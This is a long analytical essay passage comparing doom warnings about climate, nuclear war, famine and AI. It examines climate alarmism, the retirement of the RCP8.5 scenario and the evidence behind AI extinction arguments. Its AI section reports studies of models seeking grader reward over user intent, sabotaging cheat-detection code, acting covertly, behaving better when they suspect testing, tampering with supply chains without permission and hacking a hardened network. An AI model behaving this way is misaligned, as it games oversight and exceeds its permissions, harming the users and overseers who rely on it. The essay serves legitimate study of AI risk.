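In 1989 Noel Brown, a UN environment official, told the Associated Press that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the warming trend was not reversed by 2000. Critics often misquote him as saying the nations would be gone by 2000. He gave no date for the flooding, so his warning is untested and too vague to test soon.

The "twelve years left" warning has a similar history. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C, with little or no overshoot, would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. *The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Three months later Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people felt the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". She later said that only someone without social intelligence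 would take this literally. Myles Allen, who helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally terrible would happen in 2030, because the damage grows with each half-degree of warming rather than starting suddenly at a threshold.

The IPCC's actual claim has held up. Emissions rose after 2018 instead of falling, and the target is becoming unattainable, as the report implied it would. Nothing in the report supports the claim that the world will end in 2030.

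### Billions of deaths and human extinction

Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in August 2019 that science predicted the "slaughter, death and starvation" of 6 billion people this century. No IPCC assessment contains such a prediction. A few months earlier, a misquotation in *The Guardian* had made similar numbers seem credible. The newspaper reported that Johan Rockström, a leading Earth scientist, found it hard to see how a world 4 °C warmer could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". He had said eight billion, and the newspaper corrected the article, but an Extinction Rebellion spokeswoman repeated the misquotation on television.

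Daniel Bressler, then at Columbia University, calculated in 2021 that a world heading for about 4 °C of warming would suffer about 83 million extra temperature-related deaths by 2100. Hallam's figure is about seventy times as high. Bressler left out famine, flooding and war, so the total could be higher than his estimate. But anyone who claims billions of deaths needs evidence about those other causes, and Hallam offered none.

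Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist from the University of Arizona, went further in November 2016, when he told a New Zealand television programme that he could not imagine there would be a human on the planet in ten years. Warnings of human extinction rarely include a date, but this one did, and the date passed last month. Few climate scientists took it seriously.

Greta Thunberg's best-known failed prediction is less clearly a failure. In 2018 she shared an article with the comment that climate change would wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels over the next five years". She had set a deadline for giving up fossil fuels but no date for extinction, so humanity's survival in 2023, which critics pointed out, did not disprove her claim. The article was about James Anderson, a Harvard atmospheric chemist who had put the chance of any permanent Arctic ice remaining after 2022 at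 "essentially zero". His prediction could be checked and was wrong, since more than 4 million square kilometres of ice survived the summer of 2023.

Extinction from warming is still a possibility that researchers have barely studied. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected warming above 3 °C, and called for studies of whether it could cause collapse or extinction. They did not say that either was likely.

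### What RCP8.5 was for

Many of the alarming numbers in the press came from research based on a single emissions scenario, RCP8.5. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes how it came about. Climate modellers needed new scenarios by 2010 for the IPCC's next assessment. Energy modellers would normally have worked out emissions from assumptions about population, wealth and technology. To save time, they instead chose four levels of radiative forcing from published studies and planned to add a full set of social and economic assumptions later. RCP8.5 is named after its forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre.

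*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) sets out what would have to happen for forcing to get that high. The world would have 12 billion people by 2100, slow growth in incomes and no climate policy. The energy needed for each dollar of output would fall by only 0.5% a year, half the historical rate. Total energy use would almost triple and coal use would rise almost tenfold, with some of the coal turned into liquid fuel as ordinary oil became scarce.

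About 90% of the published scenarios without climate policy had lower forcing than this scenario. The designers wanted a high case, partly because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model. They did not say how likely any of the four scenarios was. During an earlier round, Stephen Schneider had argued for attaching probabilities to scenarios because policy analysts would otherwise have to guess them, but he lost that argument.

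### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCP scenarios without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show the effect of cutting emissions compared it with a low scenario. The designers had warned against this because the four scenarios rested on different assumptions. Fuller scenarios that might have ended the confusion came out in 2017, about five years late.

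Riahi and his colleagues had also called RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case" in their paper. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. He had meant that RCP8.5 was at the high end of possible futures without climate policy, but hundreds of papers used "business as usual" as if it meant the expected one. Hansen had caused the same confusion in 1988 by calling his highest scenario "business as usual".

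Critics questioned the RCP8.5 scenario early. In December 2015, Kummer called it a useful worst case but not business as usual in *A closer look at scenario RCP8.5*, a post on a blog often critical of mainstream climate science. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that its coal use was unrealistic and that such scenarios were "exceptionally unlikely", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is ‘implausible’* (2026). Experts disagreed about how likely RCP8.5 was. Hausfather mentions a survey in which energy specialists gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it at 35%.

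Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr. made the harshest attack in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021). They counted more than 8,500 papers published in under 18 months that used RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, and called the misuse one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. They blamed the IPCC for presenting RCP8.5 as "business as usual". NASA scientists replied in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, in the same magazine, that recent IPCC reports had not used that phrase, and that counting papers does not show whether their results depend on the scenario being realistic.

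That reply is correct about much of the physics. In *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), Gavin Schmidt gives the example of researchers studying a world 4 °C warmer. They need model runs that get that hot, and in the last round only SSP5-8.5 produced enough of them. How the model got there doesn't matter for this purpose, but it matters a great deal when a study estimates when damage will occur and how much it will cost. Schmidt accepts that banks and consultants have used the scenarios as if they were predictions.

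In 2020, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 as a guide to the next few decades. They found that it matched total emissions from 2005 to 2020 better than the other three scenarios did, according to TABLE, a research platform on food and the environment. But the four scenarios had barely diverged by 2020, so a good match up to then is weak evidence about 2100.

### The scenario's retirement

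Climate modellers replace their scenarios every six or seven years. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the new set on 7 April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that emissions as high as those in the SSP5-8.5 scenario "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent path of emissions. They call an outcome plausible if its likelihood is not negligible, which they admit is a subjective judgement.

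The final emissions data came out in September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | Heavy growth in fossil fuels | 4.7 °C |
| High (new) | Governments reverse climate policies | 3.3 °C |
| Medium (new) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 °C |
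| Low (new) | Rapid cuts | 1.8 °C |
| Very low (new) | The fastest cuts still plausible | 1.6 °C |
| SSP1-1.9 (old) | Rapid cuts from 2020 | 1.5 °C |

These are central estimates, and the climate may be more or less sensitive than modelled. Under current policies, the 5–95% range is 2.2 to 3.9 °C. Warming would also continue after 2100, with a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150.

The lowest emissions paths are also no longer plausible, because emissions did not start falling in 2020. Even in the very low scenario, warming now passes 1.5 °C and peaks at about 1.8 °C around mid-century before temperatures fall. That scenario requires people to remove 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150, about sixteen years of present emissions. Detlef van Vuuren told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that "we are in a much worse situation than we were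 in 15 years ago", because the Paris goals have become much harder to reach.

### Alarmism, progress or a bad label?

In response to the retirement of the RCP8.5 emissions scenario, President Trump wrote in May that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Science Feedback points out that the scientists who design the scenarios are separate from that committee, the IPCC, and they had never forecast that emissions would follow RCP8.5. *RCP8.5* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a better case. It acknowledges that the designers never intended the scenario as a baseline for a world without climate policy, and blames the many experts who presented it as one. It argues that these experts' studies sustained talk of a climate crisis and gave costly regulations a faulty basis.

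Chris Field of Stanford and Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, had given almost the opposite account in their reply to Pielke and Ritchie. They argued that warnings about a future without climate policy had encouraged the technology and policies that made RCP8.5 unlikely. If so, the scenario helped prevent the future it described. But Germany and Japan were already subsidising solar power in the 1990s and 2000s, before RCP8.5 appeared, so earlier warnings deserve more of the credit.

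Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, think that there has been real progress and that RCP8.5 was never likely. To estimate the progress, they averaged the published scenarios without new climate policy, which gave about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, and compared that with the 2.8 °C in a draft of the new medium scenario. By this estimate, policy and cheaper technology account for about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between RCP8.5 and the medium scenario, and the other degree of warming was never likely.

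Nobody can know what the world would have done without climate policy, and the scenarios behind this estimate may share a mistake. Pielke and Ritchie argue that all of them projected too much coal use. If they are right, the world was heading for less than 3.5 °C and has averted less than 0.7 °C. Hausfather, Peters and Forster point to a smaller error in the other direction, because some scenarios already included recent falls in the price of clean energy. Their division of the gap is still the best available, and it means people who presented RCP8.5 as the expected future overstated the danger by more than the world has since reduced it.

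### Warnings that fell short

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one because they value restraint and because colleagues may punish them more for a false alarm than for a missed danger.

Sea level is the best example for those who argue that climate projections were too low. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because no model could yet calculate it reliably. Readers who missed that caveat took 59 centimetres as the worst case. In 2013 the IPCC raised the top of its range to 82 centimetres. In 2001 it had also expected Antarctica to gain ice this century as snowfall increased, but satellites show that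 the continent lost about 2.7 trillion tonnes between 1992 and 2020. For Greenland, Schmidt reports that in a recent comparison none of the ice-sheet models melted as fast as the real ice, even with the warming from RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario.

The evidence that climate scientists understate their findings is strong for ice but much weaker for climate science as a whole. Brysse and her colleagues chose cases that suited their argument, and some early temperature projections were too high while others were too low. Thousands of papers also used RCP8.5, a scenario with extreme emissions, which could produce a dramatic result even if a researcher was cautious at every step of the calculation.

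### Is the language of catastrophe justified?

Mike Hulme, who founded Britain's Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research, objected to catastrophic language about climate change long before the argument over RCP8.5. In a 2006 article for the BBC, he wrote that campaigners had scolded him for not being dramatic enough, and that "the language of catastrophe is not the language of science". He thought words such as "chaotic" and "irreversible" went beyond what scientists had found and could leave the public frightened and passive. In 2019 Hulme, Shinichiro Asayama and three colleagues criticised climate deadlines in particular. They argued that when a deadline passes and life goes on, people may conclude either that the warning was false or that it is too late to act.

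The Australian climate scientist James Risbey replied in *The new climate discourse* (2008) that a statement can be alarming without being alarmist. He compared the disputed words, including "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible", with the research and judged most of them consistent with it. His strongest example was the ice sheets. Even if they take many centuries to melt, people may have only decades to prevent it, because moderate warming could be enough to start the process and energy systems change slowly. Risbey's argument justifies urgency about emissions and answers Hulme's broad complaint about vocabulary. It doesn't support Hallam's figure of 6 billion deaths or McPherson's of ten years, which were wrong or baseless.

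## What evidence does each warning rest on?

Hallam had good evidence that the world was warming, but none that warming would cause 6 billion deaths. Most extinction warnings similarly have evidence for the early steps in the chain of causes, but not for the later steps that lead to the worst outcome.

Nobody doubts what nuclear bombs themselves do, but the amount of soot that burning cities would send into the stratosphere is uncertain. Climate scientists have measured greenhouse gases and warming, and most of their early models agreed with later data, but few researchers have studied whether warming could end civilisation. In their overpopulation warnings, Ehrlich and the Paddocks used sound population figures but misjudged how fast farmers could raise output.

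| | Nuclear war | Famine | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone demonstrated the mechanism? | Yes for blast and fallout, partly for nuclear winter | Yes, but crop failure alone rarely causes mass deaths | Yes for warming, no for collapse | Only separate parts of it, in experiments |
| Have people measured its quantities? | Warheads yes, soot from cities no | Population and harvests, fairly well | Gases and temperatures, very well | Length of tasks yes, misalignment no |
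| Has a model faced later data? | Parts of it, against volcanoes and wildfires | Yes, and it failed | Yes, and it mostly passed | Only forecasts of AI's abilities |
| Is there a smaller precedent? | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Many earlier famines | Warming so far | Models that cheat or exceed instructions |
| How far do experts agree? | Widely on the deaths from blast, much less on soot | Divided in 1968, few defend it now | Almost completely on the cause of warming | Very little |
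| Which step is weakest? | From burning cities to a global winter | From population growth to mass starvation | From warming to collapse | From misbehaviour to a takeover nobody can reverse |

AI also differs from the other cases because superintelligence, the supposed source of the harm, does not exist yet. Governments had already tested hydrogen bombs when Russell warned about them. Evidence about superintelligence has to come from weaker AI systems, and much of the dispute is about whether findings from those systems would apply to it.

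### The argument in four steps

The argument for extinction by AI needs all of these to happen:

1. Someone builds AI that is far more capable than people.
2. The system is misaligned, so it pursues aims its makers did not intend.
3. People fail to notice this, or to correct it in time.
4. The result kills everyone.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) set out the usual reasons for believing that AI could cause human extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Companies that keep slow human decision-makers will lose business to companies that don't, so people will hand over control for ordinary commercial reasons. An intelligent system will not necessarily have good aims. Almost any open-ended aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and acquires resources, so a capable system will tend to seek both, which is called instrumental convergence. A conflict with humans over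 something like energy could lead to a takeover even if the system did not hate them. Nobody would be able to change the system afterwards, so its designers could not learn from the failure.

All of this reasoning is about a future system. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on each part of the argument, but they have much more on some parts than others.

### Is AI on course to outperform people?

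METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, produces the most widely cited measure of AI progress. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time the ones who succeed. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls the longer the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and that a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours.

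*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend continues for another year, the horizon will be about ten times longer, or nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might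 also change the doubling time.

Models do much worse on the work that AI companies give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours on real research, a ninth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared 80% horizons for the same models and found that estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may be due to the tasks, because some jobs in a real company are impossible as described. If a fifth of them were impossible, nobody would reach 80% success at any task length.

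At METR's doubling time, a ninefold gap would close in less than a year. But that assumes performance on real work is improving as fast as performance on METR's tasks, and Naam argues it is not. OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. Four months of data from one company is not enough to settle the question, though another year of it might be.

Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but rated the newest models' work borderline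 acceptable, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier.

Most people who expect superintelligence soon think AI will reach it by speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a company would be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

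Given the measurements, it is much more likely than it seemed five years ago that someone will build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. But the measurements aren't evidence of what such a system would try to do. An AI that could do a year's engineering in an afternoon might still do exactly what its users asked.

### Do models learn the wrong aims?

Developers train advanced models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The developers hope the model will learn to do what its users want, but it could score just as well by learning to please the grader. The difference between these two outcomes matters whenever the model can fool the grader.

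In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it followed. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. In that run, more reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to pursue a high score, an aim its makers did not intend.

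Pursuing a good score is very different from pursuing power, and a model that pursues good scores may be fairly easy to control as long as people award them. The usual reply is that a far more capable system could secure its score by taking control of those people. Nobody can test that reply on o3 because it isn't capable enough to attempt this.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one setting to another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to exploit loopholes in programming exercises and then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that using the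 loopholes was acceptable.

More capable models do not necessarily behave better. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models would attack a software supply chain by tampering with programs that other people will install. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this without permission more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

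Some of the sharpest criticism of this research came from inside the same institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Enthusiastic ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and credited the animals with human intentions. The comparison is fair to many demonstrations in which a researcher keeps developing a fictional scenario until the model does something alarming. It applies less to Højmark's experiment, which had a control because it compared versions from the same training run.

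Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry, object to any talk of "rogue models". They argue in *「超知能」近づく？* that the phrase shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that the companies are responsible, but this doesn't make the products any more predictable.

Growiec and Prettner overstate the case for the AI warnings. They write that there is a "consensus" that training models on people's ratings of their answers, the main method of correcting today's models, will not work for transformative AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. They cite only Leopold Aschenbrenner and Evan Hubinger, who are both known for their warnings. The method may well fail, but these two citations don't establish a consensus that it will.

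### Would people notice and correct it?

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an IPCC assessment for AI. More than 100 experts worked on it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of about 30 countries. The second edition, published in February 2026, concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It reported that experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is. It also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so test results may not show how they behave in ordinary use. The finding about existing systems is now ten months old, and several much more capable models have come out since.

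So far, people have caught a good deal of AI misbehaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used another AI to read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this revealed many cases of cheating and helped to show that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. Training has also reduced misbehaviour to some extent. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training o3 to follow rules against deception cut the share of tests in which it acted covertly from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it may have behaved better partly because it thought it was being observed.

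These successes are hard to interpret because nobody can count the cases of misbehaviour that went unnoticed.

The central disagreement about AI risk is whether small failures will come before large ones. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the reasoning of two computer scientists who had appeared on the same podcast. Yann LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually, fix its faults as they appear and use other AI systems for defence. Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single serious error, with no second chance. So far, faults have appeared early and done limited damage. This is consistent with LeCun's view, but Yampolskiy would also expect it while AI is too weak to resist correction, so it is of little help in deciding between them.

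Noticing a problem is not enough if nobody wants to stop. On the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI reported that its AI agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist was warning of the risks and hoping for a slowdown. OpenAI released a more capable model two months later.

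### Would losing control be fatal?

A system that escaped control would still need a way to kill people or take what they need to live. Hacking is the most relevant ability that anyone has measured carefully. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

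In April, the first model to get through an easier AISI network succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat that trend too.

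AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence that AI can break into well-protected companies. It is much weaker evidence that AI could defeat governments that were fighting back, and breaking into computers doesn't by itself kill anyone.

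In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They judged all three extremely difficult, because people are numerous, scattered and adaptable, but could not rule out extinction. The AI would need to have extinction as its aim, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and survive without human maintenance. If it killed the workers who supplied its electricity and spare parts before robots could replace them, it would stop working.

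Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would find methods no human analyst has thought of. This may be true, but it fits any result RAND could have reported, so it is not evidence. They also argue that the AI would not need to want people dead. If it covered the land with power stations and factories for its own purposes, people could die as a side effect, as many animals have died from human building. The argument is coherent, but no experiment on existing systems bears on it.

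In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then at Princeton University, objected that intelligence is not the same as power. They argued that hospitals, armies and power companies adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, so people could keep control of what matters even if AI became very clever. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition will weaken this caution. Current examples support both views, since software companies have very quickly handed most of their programming to AI while many other businesses still barely use it.

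### What a p(doom) means

A p(doom) combines these judgements into one number. Growiec and Prettner note that people typically use it for the chance of human extinction this century, but some use it for the chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives. Someone who thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of then killing everyone, could report a p(doom) of 10% under the first definition or 20% under the second.

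The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith showed his working in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considered the period up to 2070 and assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had happened:

- People can build AI that plans and acts strategically: 65%
- They have strong incentives to build it: 80%
- Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%
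- Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage: 65%
- This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power: 40%
- That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe: 95%

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's 5% refers to a permanent loss of power, which people might survive. He later raised it to more than 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps turns moderate disagreements about each step into large disagreements about the result. Someone who gives each of four steps a 50% chance gets about 6% overall, while 80% per step gives 41% and 20% per step gives 0.16%. Yudkowsky has objected that splitting an event into many stages can produce a misleadingly low answer, because people forget how much more likely the later stages become once the earlier ones have happened.

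Nobody can measure the chance of extinction from AI by counting past cases, so a p(doom) can only be as good as the evidence for its separate steps. The risk of losing a space shuttle could eventually be counted. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate had also been an opinion, but they had based it on tests of the parts and the record of other rockets.

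### What surveys and forecasters say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those they had contacted. They worded the extinction question in three ways for different groups, each time asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table also gives results from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the question covered extinction alone.

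| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

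The survey answers are inconsistent. The median probability of disaster from failing to control AI was twice the median for disaster from advances in AI of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate and were reacting to the wording. The means were between 14% and 19%, well above the medians, because a minority gave very high figures.

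Publishing research on AI does not make someone an expert on extinction. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central part of the argument for extinction risk, so the rest cannot have weighed that part.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about both AI and nuclear war in the same tournament. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, and the organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The AI specialists' median estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear risk was about seven times the superforecasters', so most of the gap on AI may have little to do with AI. Specialists know more about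 their subject, but people who fear a danger are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss the question for eight weeks, which hardly narrowed the gap. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Koçak and her colleagues found a similar pattern when they used language models to extract the reasoning of podcast guests. Optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly agreed on present facts, but disagreed about what would cause what and how fast AI would improve. The guests all came from one podcast and may not be typical.

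Both groups in the tournament underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. More recent forecasts have sometimes been closer. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of about 15 to 40. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR measured 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

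People who underestimated AI progress have reason to think very capable AI is more likely to come soon than they had believed, but their mistake is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would be misaligned or fatal. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early results in 2025, specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate across all subjects. Participants with better short-term records did not give consistently higher or lower chances of extinction than the rest, so the early results could not show whose long-range estimates to trust.

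## Do AI warnings share the form of the earlier ones?

Forecasters' track records do not yet show whose extinction estimates to trust, so many people judge the AI warnings by how they sound and who gives them. To critics, the AI warnings sound like the older ones, or like a sermon about how the end is near, everyone will die, and people must change their ways. Readers can check this impression against the texts of the warnings.

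### Six features of the founding texts

| Text | How near | How total | Who is to blame | Remedy | How certain | Good future offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Any future world war | Possibly everyone | All who cannot forget their quarrels | Abolish war | Possible | "a new Paradise" |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | The 1970s | Hundreds of millions | Too many people | Population control | Certain | Fewer, better-fed people |
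| Schell, 1982 | At any moment | Possibly everyone | Everyone who consents to the weapons | Disarm and give up sovereignty | Possible, but to be treated as certain | Survival |
| Hansen, 1988 | Already under way | More heatwaves | Nobody named | None proposed | 99% sure the warming is real | None |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | No date | Possibly everyone | Nobody named | Make it a global priority | Not stated | None |
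| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No date | Everyone | Whoever builds superintelligence | International halt | Close to certain | Survival |

The nuclear and AI texts are most alike in the size of the harm they describe. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) argued that extinction is a different kind of loss from a war that kills almost everyone, and he illustrated this with two imagined disasters. In one, a nuclear war leaves a few million survivors, who may eventually repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everybody but does no other harm, so nobody dies early and the world slowly empties. Schell called the loss of all later generations a "second death", separate from the deaths of the living. People who want governments to put extinction by AI ahead of smaller disasters often make the same argument.

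Russell and Schell both ended by offering their readers a choice between life and death. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955, Pugwash text), people who remember their humanity can reach "a new Paradise", but if they cannot, they face "the risk of universal death". Schell wrote, "Two paths lie before us. One leads to death, the other to life." The same pattern appears long before the bomb in Deuteronomy, where Moses sets life and death before the Israelites and tells them to choose life. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a similar choice, but the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement has no deadline, choice or appeal to the reader.

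Russell was more certain when he first used his closing line, in a BBC talk of December 1954 called "Man's Peril". McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* quotes him telling listeners who could not forget their quarrels that "nothing lies before you but universal death". The later version, which ten other people also signed, called universal death a risk. A statement that many experts must sign tends to lose its strongest claims, which probably also explains why the Center for AI Safety's sentence is so much milder than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

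Ehrlich had no co-signatories to restrain him, but he titled his last chapter "What If I'm Wrong?". He answered that people would still be better fed and housed because of the effort. That would be true of growing more food, but not of compulsory birth control or ending food aid to some countries, both of which he was willing to support.

The older authors mostly spread the blame widely. Russell wanted no word in the manifesto that would appeal to one side in the Cold War more than the other. Schell borrowed Gandhi's principle that nonviolent action has no external enemy, and wrote that leaders threaten the world "only with our permission". People who warn about AI often blame a much smaller group. Coxon, in a post that Ball quotes, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His choice of targets is closer to that of Rachel Carson, whose *Silent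 Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides. According to Lockwood (2012), in *The Affective Legacy of Silent Spring*, she cast the chemical companies and the politicians who supported them as villains.

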